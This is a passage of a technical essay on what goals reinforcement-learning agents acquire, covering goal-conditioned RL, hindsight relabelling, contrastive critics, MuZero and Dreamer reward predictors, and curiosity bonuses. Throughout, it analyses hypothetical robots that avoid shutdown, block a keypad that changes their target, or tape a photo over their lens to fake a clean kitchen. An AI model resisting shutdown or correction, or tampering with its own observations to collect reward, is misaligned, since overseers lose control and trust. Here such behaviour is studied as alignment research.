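Replacing the original reward with this one doesn't change the expected return of any history-based policy. In the tiger problem, the replacement reward for opening the right-hand door after two "left" reports is about 6.7, wherever the tiger is. An agent with this goal would behave optimally in the original problem, so we can't tell from its behaviour there whether it cares about the tiger or the reports.

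An action's expected value differs between the two goals only if the relation between states and observations changes. Suppose somebody swaps the microphone's wires, so it reports the wrong side 85 percent of the time. After two "left" reports, opening the right door is still worth 6.7 under the goal over histories, but about −97 on average under the goal about the tiger. An agent that doesn't know about the swap will open the right door whichever goal it has. An agent that is told about the swap and understands it will open the left door if it wants to avoid the tiger, but still has a reason to open the right door if it has the original goal over reports.

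## Do agents trained to reach specified targets have goals over states?

The rewards in the tiger problem are consistent with either a goal about reports or a goal about the tiger. A goal over states seems more likely in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the designer trains an agent to reach whatever state it is given as a target, such as being in the kitchen.

The agent receives a target $g$ along with the state, so its policy is $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. (Researchers usually call $g$ a goal, but "target" avoids confusion with whatever the trained agent itself favours.) A function $m$ picks out the features of a state that matter for the target, and the reward for reaching state $s'$ is

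$$r_g(s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(s') = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, battery charge and wheel speed, while $m(s)$ is just its position.

The approach goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which presented an algorithm that learned to reach changing targets and transferred what it learned about one target to others. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network $V(s, g; \theta)$, with the same weights $\theta$ for all targets, to estimate the value of any state $s$ for any target $g$.

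### Learning from a failed trip

A robot that almost never reaches its target gets almost no reward to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) address this by storing each episode again with the target changed to something the robot did achieve.

Suppose the target is the office, but the robot takes a wrong turn, ends up in the kitchen and bumps into the wall:

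| Step | From | To | Reward if the target is the office | Reward if the target is the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall | corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | corridor | kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | kitchen | kitchen | 0 | 1 |

Suppose all the Q-learning estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. With the original target, every estimate stays at 0. With the kitchen as the target, the first replay raises the estimate for going from the corridor to the kitchen to 0.5. The second replay raises the estimate for stepping from the hall into the corridor to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The robot has now used a trip meant to end in the office to learn something about how to get to the kitchen.

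Relabelling is valid, like the counterfactual updates for reward machines, because the target affects what the robot does but not how the building responds. *GCHR* (2025) points out that the relabelled episode contains a success by construction.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on strings of bits, where each action flips one bit and the target is a random string. DQN alone solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the task for 50 bits, which allow about $10^{15}$ strings. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. Their learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. Relabelling worked best with four or eight extra targets per step, taken from later in the same episode.

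### Predicting which states come later

Relabelling treats the states that followed an action as examples of what the action can achieve. Contrastive methods base the whole learning algorithm on this idea. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) developed a forerunner of these methods, *C-Learning*, which trains a classifier to predict whether an observation comes from the agent's future. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified the method and showed how it relates to value functions.

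Their critic receives a state, an action and a second state. In half of the examples the second state came later in the same episode, and in the other half it is a random one. Suppose that after the robot steps into the corridor, the later state is the kitchen 40 percent of the time, whereas only 10 percent of random states are the kitchen. A perfect classifier would then give odds of 4 to 1 that the kitchen really did come later. In general, the odds are

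$$\frac{p(\text{later state} = g \mid s, a)}{p(g)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the action with the highest odds is the one most likely to lead to $g$. The policy learns to choose that action.

The numerator is also a value. Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward at each step as $1-\gamma$ times the probability that the next state is $g$. The expected return is then

$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_{t+1} = g \mid s, a).$$

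The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so this is the probability of finding the agent at $g$ after a random number of steps, with longer delays less likely. Nobody has to program a reward, because the critic learns from records of which states followed which actions. Those records mix episodes with different targets, so the critic estimates how likely the agent is to be at $g$ under its average behaviour, not when it is trying to reach $g$.

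### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones with a contrastive method. They scored each agent by how many of an episode's 1,000 steps it spent near the target:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 |
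| Four-legged robot, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The improvement in the last row is about a thousandfold, but the deeper agent still spent only 6 percent of the episode near the target. The deep contrastive agents beat all five other methods on eight of ten tasks.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid agent with a four-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 layers it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall. Performance was still improving when the critic had 1,024 layers, but the actor was kept at 512 because training became unstable with more.

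Wang and colleagues also looked at what the critics had learned about a maze in which the robot must first move away from the target. The four-layer critic seemed to rely on straight-line distance and gave high values to places on the wrong side of a wall. The 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze. An agent that walks into a wall may therefore have learned the maze's layout poorly rather than have an unusual goal.

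Depth helped much less when agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data. On OGBench, a benchmark for this setting, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. Later OGBench results for contrastive learning in general are mixed. In *MSPR* (2026), agents had to combine short recorded fragments, none of which reached the test targets. Contrastive learning averaged 30 percent success, the paper's own method 61 percent, and HIQL, which breaks a trip into intermediate targets, 87 percent. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that the best method, DCRL, succeeded 93 percent of the time with a humanoid in a giant maze. Contrastive learning averaged 62 percent with a spread of 42 points, which suggests that some runs did well and others failed almost completely.

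Researchers also disagree about what makes agents good at combining trajectory fragments. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that larger networks helped more than the choice between learning from the next estimate and learning from complete episodes. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the transitions and outcomes that the critic learns from. The scores in all of these papers measure how well agents reach the targets they are given, which is only indirect evidence about what the agents favour.

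### Part of a state, or a picture of one

In the robot-arm tasks, the target is the position of the box or puck. The full state also includes the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, which don't affect the reward. The target therefore ranks groups of states, and this can change how many targets give the robot a reason to stay on.

Suppose a box can be in four places, and a robot can shut itself down permanently at any time. If targets specify only the box's position, there are four. Three require the robot to stay on until it has moved the box. After that, the robot has no reason to stay on under any of the targets, as long as nobody else moves the box. If targets specify the full state, there are eight, because the robot can be on or off for each position of the box. Four of the eight require the robot to stay on permanently.

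Targets can also be images. Eysenbach and colleagues test their method on tasks where the agent sees only images, so the "state" in their formulas is an observation. This brings back the problem of the cleaning robot with a photo of a clean kitchen. If the robot happened to tape the photo over its lens during training, hindsight relabelling would store the episode as a success for the target "clean kitchen", and a contrastive critic would learn that taping up the photo reliably leads to that image. Both methods would train the robot to use the photo. If $m$ returned the actual condition of the kitchen, relabelling would instead record that the kitchen was still dirty.

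### Reaching, staying and stopping

"Reach the kitchen" can mean getting there at some point, being there at the end, or spending as much time there as possible. Suppose three robots each arrive on the third step. One stays, one leaves and returns every second step, and one never comes back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the contrastive objective scores them as follows:

| Behaviour after arriving | In the kitchen at some step | In the kitchen at step 10 | Discounted probability |
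|---|---|---|---|
| stays | yes | yes | 0.81 |
| returns every second step | yes | no | 0.43 |
| never returns | yes | no | 0.08 |

Eysenbach and colleagues describe their objective as going to the target and staying there. If the episode ended on arrival, all three robots would do equally well. The first column corresponds to the LTL formula `F kitchen`, and the third column ranks whole sequences of states by a discounted sum.

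Andrychowicz and colleagues use several of these criteria. In the bit-flipping task, an episode counts as a success if the string matches the target at any step. In the robot tasks, the object must be close to the target at the end. The training reward is −1 for every step on which the object is out of place and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to every reward, which gives rewards of 0 and 1, wouldn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But if episodes ended on arrival and there were no discounting, the agent would have a reason to hurry with rewards of −1 and 0 but not with rewards of 0 and 1.

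Another complication is that the 2017 method's value estimates treat the task as if it continued forever, because the method discounts the last step of an episode like any other. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value of never reaching the target is −50, even though no training episode lasts long enough to accumulate that penalty.

These details affect whether the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown. As with "always" tasks, a robot that has to keep meeting a target has a reason to stay on only if shutting down might make it lose the target. If the robot is in the kitchen and somebody might push it out, "stay there" gives it a reason to remain on, but "get there once" does not, because it has already got there.

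### The target is an input

The same weights can take the robot to the kitchen in one episode and to the office in the next. The network ranks states only when given a target, so the weights alone may contain an ability to pursue many goals without favouring any. Training can encourage this even when the designer cares about only one target. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that agents learned faster with many targets than with one, and recommend training on many even in that case.

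In a goal-conditioned agent, the target is the kind of parameter that the retargetability theorems vary, and a user can change it without retraining the agent. The counting arguments also fit this setting unusually well, because the designer actually draws targets at random. In the earlier corridor with ten possible destinations, eight gave the robot a reason not to shut down immediately. A robot trained on all ten would practise staying on for most of its targets.

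Eysenbach and colleagues train the policy on targets drawn at random from the agent's past experience, so a state the agent has rarely visited is rarely a target. If the robot seldom shut down in training, it would get little practice at shutting down on request. Researchers could test for a bias by giving the agent the off state as its target. An agent that only pursues its targets should shut down, but one that has learned a general habit of staying on might not.

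It is also unclear whether such an agent would resist a change of target. In the 2017 method, the target stays fixed during each episode, so the robot never loses reward because someone changed it, and gets no practice at preventing changes. But if a keypad in the hall set the robot's destination and people used it during training, a robot heading for the kitchen could learn that blocking the keypad makes it more likely to get there.

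### What a competent agent has to know

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can pursue enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. Their goals are LTL formulas about actions as well as states. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of $n$ subgoals, or a choice between sequences of at most $n$ subgoals. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible policy, so an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 90 percent as often as that policy on every goal up to depth $n$.

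The proof extracts the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot presses the button in an unreliable lift ten times, and the lift moves with probability 0.7 each time. The robot must choose in advance between two goals, "the lift moves at most $r$ times" and "it moves more than $r$ times":

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ | Chance of more than $r$ | Better choice |
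|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than $r$ |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than $r$ |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most $r$ |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most $r$ |

An optimal robot switches at $r = 7$. Anyone who sees this can work out that the lift's probability of moving is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without seeing the lift or looking inside the network. More presses narrow the range. For a transition with true probability $P$, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

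$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.14 at a depth of 11 and 0.045 at a depth of 101. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy at a depth of 901 must still encode this probability to within 0.045. The bound can be loose for rare events. If $P = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error at a depth of 101 can be almost five times as large as $P$.

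The bound is useless for $n = 1$, and a second theorem shows that a better proof would not help. A myopic agent, which only needs to achieve its goal on the next step, can be optimal without encoding any information that limits the value of any one transition probability. To choose between two buttons, for example, it needs to know which is more likely to open the door, but not whether the chances are 90 and 20 percent or 60 and 50 percent.

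Both theorems assume that the environment is finite, that the agent fully observes it, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption lets the agent return to the lift for another try. A permanent off state violates this assumption, so the theorems do not directly cover the environments that matter most for arguments about shutdown.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. Their average error was still low, and it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth the agent could handle.

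*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose actions at random and to agents that see only part of the world. One exception is when every state looks the same to the agent. Its best policy may then not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its behaviour. According to the paper, the goals in the original proof mainly test whether the agent can tell which of two events is more likely, rather than whether it can navigate its environment.

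### Certifying one transition at a time

Being reliable on every goal up to some depth is a lot to ask. Lu and colleagues argue that real agents know some parts of their environment much better than others, and that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, then

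$$|\hat P - P| \leq \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

For $P = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, the maximum error is 0.017, compared with 0.045 under the earlier bound. But the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so in this example the earlier bound is tighter from a depth of about 1,500. The certification procedure checks whether the true probability falls in the range implied by the agent's choices, so someone who doesn't know that probability can calculate the estimate but can't carry out the check.

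Both results are about what an agent knows. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues compare this with their own method, which infers the model from the agent's behaviour and goals. Because the experimenter supplies the goals, the theorem can't reveal which outcomes the agent would favour without them. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan.

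An agent can't avoid shutdown for the sake of its goal unless its policy somehow reflects what shutdown would do, so this knowledge still matters for instrumental convergence. But it is also useful for opposite targets. A robot that can predict which button turns it off can use that prediction to avoid the button if its target is to reach the kitchen, or to press it if its target is to be off.

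## What does the reward predictor in a learned world model score?

Some agents predict both the effects of their actions and the reward, and they choose or learn their actions by maximising the predicted reward. The component that predicts reward resembles a utility function more than any other part of a trained agent does, so it is a natural place to look for the agent's goal domain. Its input is a latent state, a vector that a network computes from past observations and actions. How accurately this vector represents the true state of the world depends on training.

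### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent that plans with a model it has learned. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. MuZero learns three functions together:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a latent state $x_0$.
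- The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: $(r_k, x_k) = g(x_{k-1}, a_k)$.
- The prediction function gives a policy and a value for each latent state: $(p_k, v_k) = f(x_k)$.

MuZero's representation function reads the last eight positions in Go and shogi. In chess it reads the last 100 so that MuZero can predict draws correctly, since a game can end in a draw when a position has occurred three times, and the current position doesn't show whether that has happened. In Atari games it reads the last 32 images and the 32 actions that led to them, because an action doesn't always have a visible effect. The reward predictor can therefore predict different rewards for two histories that contain the same images but different actions. A goal over action-observation histories can depend on that difference, but a goal over observation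 histories can't.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search. Each simulation starts at $x_0$ and follows actions that have a high estimated value, are likely under the policy or have had few visits so far. When it reaches a new latent state after $l$ steps, it adds up the predicted rewards and the value at the end:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v_l.$$

Suppose a robot considers going from the hall to the corridor and then to the office. If the dynamics function predicts rewards of 0 and 1 for these two steps, the final value is 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the plan scores 0.9. The search averages these scores for each action and favours the actions it visited most. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

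For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, applies the dynamics function to the next $K = 5$ actions and compares its predictions with what happened. If $u$ is the observed reward, $y$ the target for the value and $\pi$ the policy that the search recommended, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k}, v_k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_k)\bigr] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

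The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. No term in the loss compares $x_k$ with the state of the environment, or even with the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

### The parcel that changes colour

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines what a model must get right if it is used only to calculate values. For a policy and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the Bellman update is the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $v$ at the next state.

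Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a robot in the corridor has a red or a blue parcel, and delivering either one to the office earns 1. A model of the building predicts everything correctly except that every delivered parcel is blue. If $v$ is 0 after any delivery, the update for delivering the red parcel is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ in both the real building and the model, so the model has merged two states of the world without any error in the values. If $v$ is instead 1 for "red parcel delivered" and 0 for "blue parcel delivered", the updates differ, because the result is $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ in the building and still 1 in the model.

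A planner that uses this model can't take the colour of a delivered parcel into account, however far ahead it searches. It might also be unable to account for a person sleeping in the next room if the reward never depended on one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents disregarding such details as an advantage, since a limited network can use its capacity for the task.

Stricter requirements on the model allow fewer such mergers. A model with four states and two actions has 24 free transition probabilities. For two policies that choose different actions in every state, Grimm and colleagues' bound gives the equivalent models at most 16 dimensions of freedom if the updates must be correct for two independent functions, 8 for three and 0 for four. With four functions, only the true transition probabilities remain. This suggests that a robot trained for one reward can have a much cruder model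 than one trained to reach many different targets.

### Dreamer and the reconstruction of images

Dreamer is a series of agents that also learn a latent model but train it to reproduce what the agent sees. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as representative of latent world models. Its latent state has two parts:

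$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, o_t).$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ carries information forward from earlier steps. The stochastic state $z_t$ is a random draw from a distribution that depends on $h_t$ and the current observation $o_t$. The reward predictor reads both parts, and so do a decoder that reconstructs the observation and a predictor of whether the episode continues, written $c_t$. The main loss penalises errors in all three:

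$$-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

Two further terms train the model to predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. The model can then produce imagined rollouts, which are sequences of predicted latent states and rewards, without observations. The policy learns entirely from these rollouts, with a horizon of 16 steps and a value estimate for rewards beyond that.

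*MuDreamer* (2024) notes that all information about the observations has to pass through the latent state, because the decoder receives only $h_t$ and $z_t$. Training a Dreamer model would therefore favour recording the colour of the parcel, which MuZero's loss would not require. But the decoder reconstructs only images. If the robot has taped a photo of a clean kitchen over its lens, a latent state that describes the photo gives a perfect reconstruction, whatever the real kitchen looks like.

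For the robot that earns a reward only on its second visit to the kitchen, reconstruction also does little to train the network to record the first visit. The kitchen looks the same both times, so the decoder can reconstruct it without that record. Only the losses for reward, value and the end of the episode train the network to keep the record. If the network keeps it, the reward is Markovian relative to $(h_t, z_t)$, and the network has learned its own version of the kitchen flag.

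Those other losses may have little influence in practice. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues trained versions of DreamerV3 in which either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses did not shape the latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Relying on reconstruction works well when the images show what matters for reward, and DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Every agent they trained in Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. But *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally, and suggests that the recurrent state may lack long-term memory.

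### Dreamer 4 and wishful predictions

Dreamer 4, the next version, replaces the recurrent state with a transformer. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, and its policy then learned from imagined rollouts without playing the game. The reward predictor receives a task, such as obtaining a certain item, along with the recent images and actions.

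Two design choices are meant to stop the model from predicting success too readily. First, the part of the network that predicts future images has no access to the task. Otherwise it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one, whatever the player does. Second, half of the training data for the policy and reward predictor comes from recordings in which a player completed a task. The researchers excluded these recordings when training the image predictions, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations".

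People who played inside the model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. In the real game, the agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 hour-long episodes and a diamond in 0.7 percent. The model's context covers 9.6 seconds, so a reward for entering a kitchen twice would be hard to predict if the visits were a minute apart and nothing on the screen recorded the first. The model also sometimes changes items in the player's inventory for no reason. For the diamond task, a fixed sequence of prompts leads the agent through the intermediate steps, so part of the record of progress is outside the network, much as it would be with a reward machine.

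The policy's update also depends on whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected, but not on the size of the difference, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. So even with a perfect reward predictor, training doesn't simply maximise the total predicted reward.

### Three ways to compress a history

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, classify latent states by what they allow a network to predict:

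| Type of latent state | What it must predict |
|---|---|
| Value-predictive | the best possible return after each action |
| Self-predictive | the expected reward and the next latent state |
| Observation-predictive | the expected reward and the next observation |

An observation-predictive latent state that the network can update step by step is also self-predictive, and a self-predictive one is also value-predictive, but neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 0.9 immediately in one room and 1 a step later in another. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 0.9 in both rooms. If the other actions also have the same values in both rooms, a value-predictive latent state can represent the two rooms identically, but a self-predictive one can't, because the next reward differs. A self-predictive latent state can omit the parcel's colour, but an observation-predictive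 one has to keep it if the robot will see the parcel again.

Belief states belong to the observation-predictive type. Ni and colleagues list MuZero's type as unknown because its loss covers values and rewards but not the next latent state. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, adds a loss for the next latent state (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). That loss wouldn't be enough by itself, because a network that mapped every history to the same vector would predict its next latent state perfectly. The classification describes ideal training, and a real network may fall short of its type.

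An agent can have an implicit reward function even if no part of it predicts reward. Ni and colleagues prove that if the values are correct and the latent state predicts its successor, the expected reward is

$$R(x,a) = Q(x,a) - \gamma\,E\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(x',a')\bigr].$$

In the kitchen task, crossing from the hall for the first time has a value of 0.81 and leads to a latent state with a value of 0.9, so the implied reward is $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$. The second crossing has a value of 1 and ends the episode, so the implied reward is 1. The same calculation gives the reward implied by another agent's value estimates, although errors in those estimates carry over to the result.

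### Plans unlike those in training

A planner considers actions that the agent may never have taken, and the training data contains little information about their rewards. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

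The predictions were accurate for a step or two of the agent's usual behaviour, but the errors grew over longer sequences. He and colleagues also ranked every sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, so the agents couldn't have used those models to identify the better policies as improvements.

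In another test, He and colleagues isolated the model's contribution by no longer using the learned policy to decide which actions the search tried first, and by replacing the value estimates with random continuations inside the model. This search failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout, and on the pole it did much worse than a search with the true rules. When the learned policy guided the search, planning did better than the policy alone on the pole and the spacecraft, but not on Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the learned policy keeps the search among actions for which the model is more accurate.

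A wider search can make errors more harmful because the planner selects the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one plan is worth 0.2 and the model predicts this correctly. Another 100 plans are worth nothing, but their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The chance that at least one worthless plan looks better than the good one is about 90 percent. If the search considers only five of the worthless plans, the chance is about 11 percent.

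These tests used three simple environments and the original MuZero loss, and He and colleagues warn against applying the results to models with additional losses. The tests still show that an agent can perform well when its reward predictor is wrong about most of the things the agent could do. A better search, or a policy that no longer limits the search, could then change what the agent pursues even if the predictor stays the same.

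### What the planner maximises

Together, MuZero's functions map a stretch of history and a list of planned actions to a number. Formally, this number is a score for histories, and it tracks the state of the world only as far as the losses and the training data require.

Suppose a cleaning robot was trained with a reward for a clean kitchen, and its input, like MuZero's on Atari, is the last 32 frames and actions. It tapes a photo of a clean kitchen over its lens. For the next 32 steps, the input still includes the taping action, so the reward predictor could in principle allow for the photo. After that, if the robot has acted as it would in a clean kitchen, its input and predicted rewards must be the same as they would be there, even if the designer trained it on photos. Dreamer's recurrent state could keep a record of the photo for longer, but only if doing so helped reduce the training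 loss.

The predicted rewards also don't fully determine what the agent does. MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, when the policy network alone determined its moves. DreamerV3 doesn't search when it acts, so its reward predictor affects behaviour only through training. Whether such a policy has its own goal is a separate question.

The prediction of when an episode ends affects how these agents treat shutdown. Dreamer multiplies everything after a step by $c_t$, so once the model predicts the end of the episode, later rewards don't count. Suppose shutdown ends the episode and the model predicts a reward of 0.1 for every step the robot stays on. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, staying on forever is worth $0.1/0.003 \approx 33$, compared with 0 for shutting down. If the predicted reward is −0.1 per step, shutting down is better by the same amount.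 In MuZero, the search can continue past the end of a game, and the network learns to predict a constant value from there on. If the robot never shut down in training, neither kind of model has data on the value of shutdown, and the prediction depends on how the network generalises.

### Testing the predictor

Researchers could probe a reward predictor by giving it pairs of histories from a simulator, where they know the true state, followed by the same next action. Suppose the training reward depends only on the true state and the action:

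| What the two histories share | What differs | What equal predictions suggest |
|---|---|---|
| true state and evidence about it | the route | the predictor ignores the route |
| images and actions | true state | the predictor can't see past the images |
| true state and images | actions that had no effect | the predictor ignores ineffective actions |

The first test has to hold the evidence constant as well as the state. In the tiger problem, different reports should lead to different predictions even when the tiger is in the same place, so this difference doesn't show that the agent cares about the reports themselves.

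Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made a related comparison in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. For the same position in a game, they computed one latent state from the real observations and another by running the dynamics function forward from an earlier position. They measured how far apart the two states were and how much the resulting policies and values differed. They also compared predicted rewards with real ones in Atari games, and trained a decoder to turn the latent states back into images.

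The differences generally grew with the number of steps. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded positions followed the real game fairly well even after long sequences. In Breakout, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, they did so for the five steps used in training, but not for much longer sequences. Errors were generally larger for positions from early in training, which the final agent rarely reached. The decoder couldn't recover the ball in Breakout even from the real observations. Since the agent still played well, the latent state may have contained the ball's position in a form the decoder couldn't recover, so a poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is missing.

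Guei and colleagues found that planning could make up for many of these inaccuracies, but that very large search trees reduced playing strength. Their agents weren't quite standard, because the decoder's loss also shaped the latent states, and the Atari agents had another loss that aligned predicted latent states with real ones. Each comparison used a single real history, so it tests whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether two different routes to the same state lead to the same predicted reward.

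## What do curiosity, novelty and empowerment objectives reward?

A world model's prediction errors can also serve as a reward. An agent that gets more reward for larger errors has a reason to go where it has little experience, which helps if the task almost never rewards it. Researchers call such a reward intrinsic, because the learning system computes it, and usually add it to the extrinsic reward from the task.

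Some intrinsic rewards depend on every state visit since training began, some on the current weights of a network, and some on the current episode. Empowerment, a measure of how much control the agent has over what happens next, can depend on the state alone.

### Counting visits

A simple novelty bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far, including the current one. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A robot that repeatedly crosses from the hall to the kitchen receives a smaller bonus each time for the same transition, so the bonus is non-Markovian with respect to the robot's location.

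The bonus becomes Markovian if the state includes a visit count for every room. With ten rooms and counts from 0 to 100, there are about $10^{20}$ combinations of counts. A cruder version gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to each room and nothing afterwards, so the state needs only one flag per room.

Without discounting, the total bonus depends on how many times the robot visits each room, not on the order of the visits. A hundred visits to one room earn 18.6, while ten visits to each of ten rooms earn 50.2. If the state includes the visit counts, the total therefore depends only on the starting and final states, as in chess.

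If the counts run over all of training, the bonus also depends on earlier episodes. Two robots with identical histories in the current episode can then earn different bonuses because one has trained for longer, so this kind of lifelong bonus isn't a function of the current episode's history alone.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Counts are of little use when the agent sees images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward the agent for failing to predict what its action will lead to. One network turns each state into a vector of features $\phi(s)$, and another predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is the scaled prediction error:

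$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose $\eta = 1$, the true features are $(1, 0)$ and the network predicts $(0.4, 0.2)$. The reward is 0.2. After more training the network predicts $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the reward for the same step falls to 0.01.

The choice of features matters because some things are unpredictable but irrelevant. An agent that had to predict every pixel would keep earning reward for watching leaves move in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the features by having a network predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. The leaves don't help with this prediction, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

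Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting the future altogether. They give a network $f$ random weights that never change, and train a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output for the observations the agent has seen. The bonus for an observation $x$ is

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The error tends to be high for unfamiliar observations. In a test on handwritten digits, training on more images of a digit lowered the error on new images of it. On Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN failed in the first room, agents with this bonus and no game reward found more than half of the rooms. The best agent that also received the game reward often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

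To make either bonus Markovian, the state would have to include the weights of the networks that change during training. For random network distillation, it would also have to include the running estimate that Burda and colleagues use to keep the bonus on a consistent scale. Predicting how the bonus will change requires further information, such as the training algorithm's internal variables. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the rate at which this bonus falls with repeated visits depends on how the network learns, so the bonus can't be read as a visit count.

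### Curiosity in games, and a television

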